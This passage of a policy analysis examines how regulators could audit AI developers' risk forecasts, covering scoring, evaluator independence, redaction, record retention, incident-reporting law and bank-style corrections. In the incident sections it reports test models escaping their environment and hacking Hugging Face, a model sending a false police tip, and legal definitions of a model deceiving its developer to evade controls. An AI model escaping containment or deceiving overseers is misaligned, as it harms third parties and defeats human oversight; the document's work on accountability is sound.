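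Forecasts are also harder to score because developers often replace a model before its forecasts fall due. If a safeguard had a 10% chance of failing within six months and the developer withdrew the model after three, the forecast implied about a 5.1% chance of failure while the model was in use, assuming a constant risk. If this happened to 20 of the 40 safeguards, the expected number of failures would be about three instead of four, and ten failures would give a ratio of 3.3. Counting the withdrawn models as full successes would make the developer's forecasts look more accurate than they were. Even the corrected ratio is too low if developers tend to withdraw models whose safeguards are about to fail. When the developer uses the same filter on its next model, it's simpler to keep scoring the filter.

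When a developer redefines a threshold, the auditor should score the forecast by its original wording and report the result under the new wording separately. The same applies when dates change, since Anthropic has also changed its rules on the period a risk report covers. If a developer stops running the tests the old definition required, the regulator should count the missing data against the developer.

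Some outcomes will remain in dispute, such as whether Anthropic's models had crossed its early warning threshold by July 2026. A regulator could ask a panel for the probability that they had and use it as the outcome, so an answer of 60% would count as 0.6 instead of 0 or 1. This would keep the case in the audit without treating it as settled.

The hardest outcomes to audit are those that only the developer can see, such as the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. A regulator could require the developer to state in writing whether each safeguard held, and then check a random sample. If a developer reported that 30 safeguards held when five had failed, an auditor who inspected ten of the 30 at random would have an 89% chance of picking at least one of the five. But the auditor would need access to the live system, as well as the developer's records, to recognise a failure.

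### Comparison forecasts

A ratio of 2.5 would not show that the developers' commercial interests had affected their forecasts, because outsiders might have made the same error. A regulator therefore needs independent forecasts on the same questions.

Suppose outsiders had given each of the 40 safeguards a 20% chance of failing. They would have expected eight failures, and their average error would have been five percentage points, compared with 15 for the developers. The difference of ten points would be the developers' excess optimism.

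Comparing a developer's forecasts with those of outsiders is only fair if the outsiders see the same evidence as the developer and make their forecasts before the outcomes are known. A second group of outsiders could make forecasts using only the published documents. If it did much worse than the first group, the documents probably left out something important.

A panel of experts could supply these forecasts, but it would be slow and expensive. Five experts spending an hour on each of the 40 safeguards would need 200 hours of expert time. Experts without a product to sell can also be badly wrong, as several were about the pace of AI progress in 2026.

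AI forecasters cost much less than skilled people and now seem to forecast about as well on general questions. Professionals beat AI programs in early comparisons on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, but the programs have improved a great deal since then.

This skill may not carry over to safeguards, because questions on forecasting platforms usually have public outcomes and forecasters can find relevant news. There is also a conflict of interest, because the strongest AI forecasters tend to run on models made by the companies under audit. A regulator could use models from several companies and never let a model forecast its own developer's results, but developers wouldn't want their confidential documents sent to a competitor's model. Running a freely downloadable model on the regulator's own computers would avoid this, probably with some loss of accuracy. A sensible start would be to use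 AI for every question and a human panel for a random sample, to check whether the AI forecasts are accurate.

### Regulators, auditors and evaluators

Three kinds of organisation could carry out the audit, and they have different weaknesses:

| | Regulator | Licensed auditor | Evaluator such as METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the law grants, which is little in California | Unredacted versions of published documents, under the Illinois law | Internal systems and staff, by agreement |
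| Who pays | The public | Usually the developer | Donors, in METR's case |
| Can the developer end the arrangement? | No | It may be able to hire someone else | Yes |
| Main weakness | Few specialists | Wants the developer to hire it again | Depends on the developer's goodwill |

A regulator is best placed to compare developers, because it can apply the same rules to all of them. But it will have trouble finding independent specialists. In their Carnegie study, Singer, Ziosi and others say that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI. Of the study's writers and advisers, one now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, one for Anthropic and one for OpenAI.

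*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for private auditors. It proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. It also proposes standard terms, to stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and a body that could remove auditors' accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that could be paid to do such audits, including METR, so they are not neutral about whether there should be more auditing. Their safeguards against conflicts of interest are still sensible.

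METR already has more experience inside these companies than most other evaluators, but not everyone trusts its independence. The newsletter writer Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks accountants in the same position would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

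*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to a man who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials replied that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at the companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

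Dividing the work between the regulator and auditors or evaluators would help. The regulator could choose the forecasts, write the resolution rules and do the scoring, which is mostly clerical work and arithmetic. Auditors or evaluators could collect the outcomes inside the company. An evaluator who was too friendly with the company could still overlook a failure, but couldn't decide which forecasts counted or how to present the result.

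### Access, payment and the right to redact

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

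An audit of forecasts would need at least level 2, because many outcomes are visible only inside the company. Even then, an auditor could not rule out that a developer had hidden a failure.

Anthropic has recently improved access for outside evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) said the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require the six-member METR team to redact certain sensitive findings. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

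METR's agreements with developers have varied a lot within a single year:

| METR's work | Could the company block publication? | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Some evaluations before 2026 | Yes, METR had to submit them for approval | Varied by agreement |
| Pilot with four companies, February to March 2026 | No, but a company could withdraw silently | Companies removed some details, and METR noted this only where it thought it highly relevant |
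| Review of Anthropic's misalignment chapter, October 2026 | Yes | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | METR controlled its own conclusions | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote the misalignment review, said that the publication process had not changed any of their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before the October announcement and expected different terms in future. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose any redactions by Anthropic and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

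Letting developers withdraw silently would be especially harmful in an audit of forecasts. Suppose six developers take part and have observed-to-expected ratios of 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4.5, which average 2. If the two with the highest ratios withdraw before publication, the average falls to about 1.1 and the industry appears almost unbiased.

METR also said that it needed good relationships with the companies in its pilot, and that this affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These compromises may have been reasonable for a voluntary project, but an audit of forecasts has to make comparisons.

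A fair rule would let developers correct factual errors and remove details that would help attackers or competitors, but not remove scores or veto the report. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio already tells developers they may not redact its results to conceal unfavourable findings, and it says whether any redactions affect its conclusions. The regulator should receive the unredacted report, as Brundage and colleagues recommend in some cases.

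Paying auditors is a simpler problem. METR took no money from Anthropic for its November assessment, although it accepted free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But an annual audit of every large developer shouldn't depend on donations. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. The regulator could charge every large developer a fee and assign the auditors itself.

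### Developers' objections

Developers could object that they already spend a lot of time on safety reports and that audits would add to that work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, and the company's own staff had to spend time on it too. An audit of forecasts would also need people to classify them. If two coders each spent 15 minutes on every forecast in a batch of 500, that would take 250 hours.

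These costs are small for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but they could seriously burden smaller developers, which is a good reason to exempt those developers. Qualified people may also be scarcer than money. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

Secrecy is a stronger objection. Anthropic said it redacted parts of the November assessment to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data in May. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

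Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and, at the strictest level, refers to unreleased models only by codename. An audit's published results also need much less secret information than an assessment of research speed. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to train a model from a statement that ten of 40 safeguards failed. Naming a safeguard that is still broken could help an attacker, so the regulator should publish the details only after the developer has fixed the problem.

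The most serious objection is that audits would make developers less candid. A company that expects someone to score its forecasts may write vaguer ones, exaggerate every risk to be safe, or avoid running tests that might reveal a problem. No AI regulator has tried such an audit, so nobody knows how large this effect would be.

Vagueness is the easiest of these to discourage, because the regulator would publish each developer's unauditable share. To discourage exaggeration, it could also publish the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes. Lower scores are better. If ten of the 40 safeguards fail, the scores are:

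| Forecast for every safeguard | Average error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 points too optimistic | 0.21 |
| 25% | None | 0.19 |
| 50% | 25 points too pessimistic | 0.25 |

A developer that said 50% for everything would score worse than one that honestly but wrongly said 10%. So a developer would not benefit from exaggerating the risk to be safe, at least for events that happen this often.

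A developer that faces a fine whenever a safeguard fails unexpectedly has a reason to say as little as possible. The good-faith exemptions in the state laws reduce that incentive, and the regulator could go further by promising not to penalize honest forecasting errors. It should also record who found each error, so that a company that investigates its own failures doesn't look worse than one that never checks.

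Stopping companies from avoiding bad news is much harder. To detect strategic misrepresentation, an auditor would want to compare a company's published estimates with its staff's private ones. But if employees know that auditors will read their drafts, they may stop writing down their doubts. As a compromise, a few employees could send the regulator their own probabilities when the company publishes its report, with a guarantee that nobody at the company will see individual answers. They could still skew their answers to protect the company, but they would have less reason to do so than in a document their managers will read.

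## Records a regulator would need to keep

An auditor can score a forecast only if someone kept a record of it and enough evidence to tell what happened. Companies could easily keep these records, but California and New York require very few of them. The gaps are worse for records of outcomes, because developers did not have to report some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026.

### A record for one forecast

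A standard form would partly address Cotra's complaint that companies' claims about risk are too imprecise to check. The example below is for an invented model, Larch 2, whose developer has estimated how likely its bioweapon filter is to fail.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "On at least one day from 1 March to 31 August 2027, our biological filter will fail to scan more than 1% of outside messages to Larch 2." |
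| Date | 20 February 2027 |
| Author's role | Head of safeguards |
| Probability | 10% |
| Model version | Larch 2.0, with version 7 of the filter |
| Evidence relied on | Test of 5,000 requests on 12 February, with full transcripts |
| Dissenting estimates | Security engineer: 25%, because nobody has tested the contractors' platform. Product manager: 5% |
| Resolution rule | For each day, an auditor compares the number of outside messages the model answered with the number the filter scanned. If either count is missing, the forecast counts as a failure of the filter |
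| Due date | 30 November 2027 |
| Outcome | The filter failed. From 9 to 14 June, a software update switched it off for contractors, who sent 2.3% of outside messages |
| Later edits | On 2 May the developer changed "outside messages" to "customer messages" |

The last entry changes the result because contractors aren't customers. Under the May wording, the filter would count as having held, so an auditor who found only the latest version on the company's website would have scored the forecast as a success.

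The dissenting estimates show that someone at the company had identified the weak point. They also let an auditor compare the published figure with private ones, which is one way to look for strategic misrepresentation. The form records each estimator's role instead of their name, which protects individuals but still shows whether their job depends on the release.

The resolution rule is designed to detect when a filter is off without anyone knowing. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the same comparison would have shown around 133 million exchanges and no scans. Counting missing data as a failure also gives the developer a reason to keep logging.

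### What the laws preserve

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The final text of New York's RAISE Act, in *S. 8828*, has the same rule.

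This rule covers only information that a developer redacts from a published document. If the developer leaves an embarrassing test out of the document, the rule doesn't require it to explain the omission or keep the information. Both laws require only summaries of risk assessments, which makes such omissions easy, although the ban on misleading statements might cover a serious one.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how little the rule protects. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluator saw five passages that the public version left out. It also received a private supplement with an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for faster AI research, and details of the staff survey. If the report counts as a document published to comply with SB 53, Anthropic has to keep the five passages until 2031. The rule doesn't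 appear to cover the supplement, though an auditor would probably find it more useful than the passages.

Both states had considered stronger rules. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol for as long as the model was available plus five years. The copy would have had to include the dates of any revisions, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex, and the Attorney General could have seen it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes similar duties in an earlier version of New York's law, including a yearly audit and a requirement to keep its summary for the life of the model plus five years. The final version dropped the audit and the state's right to see unredacted protocols.

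Under European rules, developers keep more records. The AI Act requires technical documentation that includes a model's evaluation results. Signatories to the Code of Practice keep their documentation for at least ten years after they put the model on the market. They send their risk reports to the AI Office essentially unredacted, but may remove sensitive details from the public summaries.

| Record | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
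|---|---|---|
| Old versions of documents | No rule | Ten years for model documentation |
| Redacted text | Five years, held by the developer | The AI Office receives it |
| Raw test results | No rule | Ten years for descriptions and results, but no general duty to keep every transcript |
| Internal estimates | Only if the developer redacted them from a published document | Only if they are in the documentation |
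| Drafts | No rule | No rule |

Even the European rules would preserve only part of the Larch 2 record. They would probably preserve the wording, date, model version and evidence, but might not preserve the dissenting estimates.

Laws in California and New York help with one of these records, the history of changes to a developer's thresholds. A developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a change to a threshold should be on the public record. Neither state requires the developer to keep the old version online, but a regulator could save a copy itself at almost no cost.

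### Incidents that developers don't have to report

California and New York define a *critical safety incident* in the same way. It has to be one of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
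- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Under SB 53, a spy could copy a company's best model without creating a reportable incident, as long as nobody got hurt. The law's whistleblower section has a wider definition, which also includes unauthorised access that leads to property damage.

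The main test of these definitions came in July 2026, when two models in internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Within days, Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes. California's law did not require a report of any of these incidents, and the public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to reveal it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The hack seems closest to the fourth category, but it would count only if the models had deceived OpenAI and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

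The European Code has broader categories and deadlines that depend on the type of harm:

| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
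| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| A serious hack that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion | Usually not reportable | Usually not reportable | Probably reportable |

The Hugging Face hack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, though it is less clear whether the rule covers a model that its developer hasn't put on the market.

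*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls the 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's law. The deadline should help officials respond to an emergency, but an audit a year later depends much more on which events developers must report than on how quickly they report them. Anthropic's filter gap, which led the company to raise a risk rating, would apparently not be reportable in either state, because nobody was hurt and no model deceived anyone.

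OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. According to Constantin, its proposal covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. This would include events like the Hugging Face hack but not a filter that silently stops working. An auditor needs to know about failures like this to score a safeguard forecast.

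Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors also want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) had gone further, proposing records of near misses as well as actual harm. Each record would include who was involved, the cause and the response, and developers would keep the code and data behind their safety evaluations. A broad rule could leave a small office with too many trivial reports to handle. One solution is to require immediate reports for serious events only, plus a quarterly list of all safeguard failures.

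### How outcome data get lost

Sometimes nobody records the data a regulator would need. The setting that turned off Anthropic's filters on contractor platforms also turned off the logs. Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept the conversations and could search them eleven months later. If it had deleted them after 30 days, it would have lost the main evidence about misuse.

Developers can also detect incidents too late. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police had marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a company that rarely looks for problems can still report on time.

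Suppose failures happen evenly over a six-month forecast period and each takes two months to come to light. An auditor who scores the forecasts on the last day of the period will miss a third of the failures. For this reason, the Larch 2 forecast is due to be scored three months after its period ends. Even three months wouldn't have been enough for a failure that stayed hidden as long as Anthropic's filter gap, so the regulator should reopen a result when new evidence appears. It should also record when each incident happened and when the developer found it. SB 53 requires only the date of the incident on the state's reporting form.

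The third problem is redaction. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's November 2026 assessment, and some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't check whether they would have interpreted it differently. SB 53's retention rule probably doesn't cover these redactions, because the assessment was published by METR, not by Anthropic to comply with the law.

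Anthropic's August report has a similar gap. It completely redacts one incident, although the Claude model that reviewed the draft rated that incident among the most informative about the models' alignment. The Next Web reports that the model's review found Anthropic could have published a more abstract version. Redacted evidence still exists, at least for a while, so a regulator could solve this problem by requiring the developer to keep it.

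### Clinical trial registration

Medicine has tried a similar system for about twenty years. A drug trial may measure many outcomes, such as deaths, blood pressure and days in hospital. If a useless drug is tested on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like a success. Researchers could then publish that outcome and leave out the rest.

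*Registration* makes this easier to detect. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless its researchers registered it in a public database before enrolling the first patient. The entry lists the primary outcome, the main result the trial will measure. The American database, ClinicalTrials.gov, keeps every earlier version of an entry with its date, so anyone can see whether the researchers later changed the outcome.

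*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease and related conditions. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. From 2000, when registration became the norm for these trials, only two of 25 did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary care also improved over the period, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

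Other evidence shows that selective reporting continued. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) found that 31% of 147 properly registered trials had published a different primary outcome from the one they registered. The change favoured a statistically significant result in 19 of the 23 cases where the researchers could tell its effect. A later project led by Ben Goldacre checked 67 trials in five top journals and found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough for a letter of correction.

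Registration therefore seems to help, but somebody has to compare the entry with the published result and enforce the reporting rules. American law requires many clinical trials to report their results within a year of finishing. In a 2020 study, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found that only 41% had done so on time, and the government had not yet fined anyone for missing the deadline.

A forecast register for AI would need a penalty like the journals' refusal to publish, and New York's law may provide one. From January 2027, large developers will be barred from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement containing the information the new office requires. The office could try to require registered forecasts in this statement, but a court might object because the items listed in the New York State Senate text concern ownership and contact details. The law also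 charges large developers for the cost of administering it, which would give the office a way to fund a register.

### Secrecy, privacy and security

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons to withhold the material from the public, but not to delete it. A regulator's archive could leak, though, and one holding every developer's secrets would be an obvious target for hackers.

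Kolt and colleagues propose that only governments receive details of how developers build their models, while evidence about risks and safeguards could also go to other developers and independent experts. Specialist agencies could hold the most dangerous material, such as the results of biological tests. Dividing the information this way would limit the damage from any one leak, although they acknowledge that details of how models are built overlap with evidence about risks and safeguards.

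Developers may also send the state vaguer summaries because they worry about breaking confidentiality agreements. They often work with other companies' confidential information, and Andrea Martinez points out in a legal commentary that SB 53's right to redact applies only to published documents. Explicit legal protection for confidential submissions would reduce the incentive to be vague.

Privacy is a stronger argument than storage cost against keeping everything. Conversations with AI models can include medical problems, legal trouble and business secrets, and European data protection law doesn't allow companies to keep personal data longer than they need it. Storage would cost little, because 133 million exchanges at 10 kilobytes each would take up about 1.3 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

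A developer could keep the filter's counts and decisions for years but the full text of only a small random sample of conversations. A sample of one in a thousand from 133 million conversations would be large enough to reveal common failures, since it would contain 133,000 conversations and a fault that affected one in 10,000 would appear about 13 times. Sampling works badly for rare misuse, though. The same sample would most likely have contained none of the 62 high-risk transcripts Anthropic's search found that didn't come from its own teams or safety exercises. Developers would therefore need to keep flagged conversations as well, but if the flagging system itself has failed, a sample can't replace the full text of all conversations.

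### Sealed deposits and digital fingerprints

A developer can prove that it made a forecast on a certain date without showing it to anyone. It does this with a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters, which serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. The process has four steps:

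1. The developer completes the forecast record and adds a long random number to it.
2. It calculates the fingerprint and sends it to the regulator.
3. The regulator publishes the fingerprint with the date.
4. When the forecast falls due, the developer hands over the file, and the auditor checks that the fingerprint matches.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the only secret in the file were a probability in whole percentages, a competitor could calculate all 101 possible fingerprints and see which one matched.

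Fingerprints don't prevent the developer from losing or deleting the file. A *sealed deposit* addresses this by giving an encrypted copy to an independent organisation. Three trustees could each hold part of the key, so that any two could open the file when the forecast fell due or a court ordered it. Deposits would suit dissenting estimates and raw test results, which developers have reasons to keep private for a few years but auditors may need later.

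A dishonest developer could still deposit eleven versions of the same forecast, with probabilities from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and later open only the most accurate one. The regulator can prevent this by accepting one numbered forecast per question and requiring the developer to open every one it deposits.

Neither method shows that a record was honest or complete when the developer made it. If a filter's logging is off, the developer will deposit a log with entries missing, and the fingerprint will still match.

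## Whether a correction can be applied to AI risk estimates

British officials correct a cost estimate by adding a percentage to it. This doesn't work for probabilities or words, which is how AI developers mostly state risks. Adding 150% to a 50% chance of failure gives 125%, which is impossible, and a percentage can't be added to "very low".

### Converting an uplift to odds

A regulator can avoid impossible probabilities by correcting the odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9 and a 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose an audit finds that safeguards with a stated 10% chance of failing failed 25% of the time. The developers understated the odds threefold. A new forecast of 2% can then be corrected as follows:

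1. Convert it to odds: 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0204.
2. Multiply by three: 0.0612.
3. Convert back to a probability: 0.0612 ÷ 1.0612 = 5.8%.

This assumes that developers understate all odds by the same factor, and an audit of 10% forecasts gives no evidence about that. The same audit result could come from quite different mistakes, which imply different corrections for smaller probabilities:

| The developer's mistake | Stated 10% | Stated 1% | Stated 1 in 10,000 |
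|---|---|---|---|
| Understates all odds threefold | 25% | 2.9% | 1 in 3,300 |
| Multiplies together safeguards that it thinks fail 10% of the time but that fail 25% of the time | 25% | 6.3% | 1 in 256 |
| Overlooks a fault that disables everything 16.7% of the time | 25% | 17.5% | 1 in 6 |

For a stated risk of 1 in 10,000, the largest corrected estimate is more than 500 times the smallest. Finding out which correction is right would require comparing forecasts that low with outcomes, and disasters are too rare for that.

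Bank supervisors deal with tiny probabilities by setting a floor. Under the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, international rules for banks that use their own risk estimates, a bank can't put the chance of a company defaulting within a year below 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. The PRA's *Credit risk* describes a British proposal that goes further, restricting banks' own estimates for loans that rarely default, such as those to governments and other banks. An AI regulator could similarly refuse to rely on any probability of disaster below a fixed level. The level would be arbitrary, but the regulator could set it without measuring how wrong the developer was.

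Verbal ratings must be converted to numbers before anyone can correct them this way. Ziosi and colleagues point out that Europe's Code of Practice accepts a word such as "moderate" as a risk estimate. Collman and colleagues want companies to put a number on their uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and to update it as they learn more. They respond to the objection that critics would attack the numbers by saying that this is largely the point. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers can suggest more precision than the evidence supports, but a developer can reduce that problem by giving a range.

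### Shrinking a correction when data are scarce

If the audit covered only 40 forecasts, ten of which failed, part of the apparent threefold error could be bad luck. Statisticians allow for this with *shrinkage*, which moves an estimate towards a default value, by more when there is less data.

A simple method is to add imaginary forecasts that turned out exactly as stated. If the regulator adds 40 imaginary safeguards, of which four failed, the total is 14 failures out of 80, or 17.5%. The correction to the odds falls from 3 to 1.9, and a stated 2% becomes 3.75% instead of 5.8%. With the same 40 imaginary cases, the correction depends on the amount of real data:

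| Real forecasts of 10% | Failures | Correction without shrinkage | Correction with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 10 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 400 | 100 | 3 | 2.8 |

The number of imaginary cases is a judgement, so the regulator should fix it before seeing the results. The regulator also has to choose the default. Shrinking towards no change treats developers as unbiased until the data show otherwise. A regulator persuaded by the evidence from mines and railways could instead shrink towards a factor of, say, 1.5, and one assessing a single developer could shrink towards the industry average.

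Medical researchers have a similar problem when they use a model built on one group of patients to predict outcomes in another. Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, found that simple updates to the model were better than extensive revisions, which researchers should attempt only if they have fairly large samples and use shrinkage. The simplest update in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, by Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, changes a single number in the model, which multiplies all the predicted odds by the same factor.

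Even checking such a model takes a lot of data. Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues (2005), in *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies*, suggest at least 100 cases in which the event happened and 100 in which it didn't. If a quarter of safeguards failed, an AI regulator would need 400 forecasts to get 100 failures.

### How supervisors correct banks' estimates

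Banks, like AI developers, assess their own risks, and supervisors have long used each bank's record to correct some of its estimates. A bank calculates its *value at risk*, a loss it expects to exceed on 1% of trading days, and must hold capital equal to a multiple of a similar figure. In its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), the Basel Committee told supervisors to count the days in the past 250 on which a bank lost more than it had estimated. A bank with accurate estimates would have 2.5 such days on average.

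| Days with a larger loss than estimated | Zone | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 |

The yellow zone exists because no single cut-off works well. Penalising banks for five or more bad days would penalise 10.8% of accurate models. Starting at seven would penalise only 1.4% of them, but would miss 37.5% of models whose estimates covered 97% of days instead of 99%. In the yellow zone, the multiple therefore goes up unless the bank can show that it shouldn't. In the red zone, the increase is nearly automatic. The committee chose increases that would roughly restore 99% coverage, and allowed for extreme losses being more common than a normal distribution implies. In a later version of the table, published by the BIS, the multiple starts at 1.5 and rises to 2, the same maximum increase of one third.

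If an AI regulator applied the same statistical cut-offs to 40 safeguards, each with a stated 10% chance of failing, the yellow zone would start at seven failures and the red zone at 12. A developer whose forecasts were accurate would be in the green zone 90% of the time. A developer whose safeguards actually failed 25% of the time would be in the green zone about 10% of the time, yellow 62% and red 28%. Its expected ten failures would put it in the yellow zone, where it would have to explain them.

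The banks' record shows that a quiet period can be misleading. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. On average, banks lost more than their estimate on 0.54 days per quarter, close to the expected 0.63. But the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, during the financial crisis. A regulator looking only at the first five years would have thought the estimates far too cautious, just before they became far too low. The Basel rules never reduce the multiple for a good record, and an AI regulator would be wise to do the same.

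### Four alternatives to a numerical uplift

A regulator can respond to optimism without multiplying a probability. It could raise every verbal rating by one level, require a wider safety margin, obtain an outside estimate, or give extra review to developers with poor records. The table compares these with a numerical uplift on four problems:

| | No agreed reference class | Models change faster than the record grows | Developers shade their estimates | Unfairness to candid developers |
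|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical uplift | Serious | Serious | Serious | Serious if based on each company's record |
| Verbal rating raised one level | Avoided, but the step is arbitrary | Avoided | Serious | Moderate |
| Wider safety margin | Avoided, but the width is arbitrary | Small | Small if outsiders can repeat the tests | Small |
| Outside estimate | Outsiders lack one too | Small | Small if outsiders collect their own evidence | Small |
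| Extra review after a poor record | Small, as each developer is judged by its own forecasts | Serious | Moderate | Serious |

Raising a rating from "very low" to "low" is easy to explain, but it matters only if the new rating triggers some action. If a regulator had raised all of Anthropic's ratings by one level in August 2026, it would have raised the weapons rating that the company had just corrected on its own. Anthropic would then have had a higher rating than a company that had made the same mistake and not corrected it.

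A safety margin makes a developer act before it reaches a threshold. Europe's Code already requires one, to allow for weak tests, later improvements to a model and safeguards that people bypass or switch off. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' frameworks often omit it. With a 20% margin on Anthropic's research threshold of two, the company would have had to act at 1.6. Its private estimate of just below two would have required it to act, and whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2.03 would have mattered much less. However, a margin will make some developers take expensive precautions too early.

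The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017) tell banks to correct known biases first, which can move an estimate up or down, and then add a margin for the remaining uncertainty, which can only make the estimate more cautious. A bank can eventually remove the part of the margin that covers missing data or poor methods by fixing those problems, but the part for ordinary estimation error is permanent. Three British lenders' associations, the BBA, BSA and CML, objected to the permanent part and said margins should be temporary. For AI, the part for missing data would be especially useful, because a developer whose logs had been switched off would have a wider margin added to its risk estimate until it had reliable logs.

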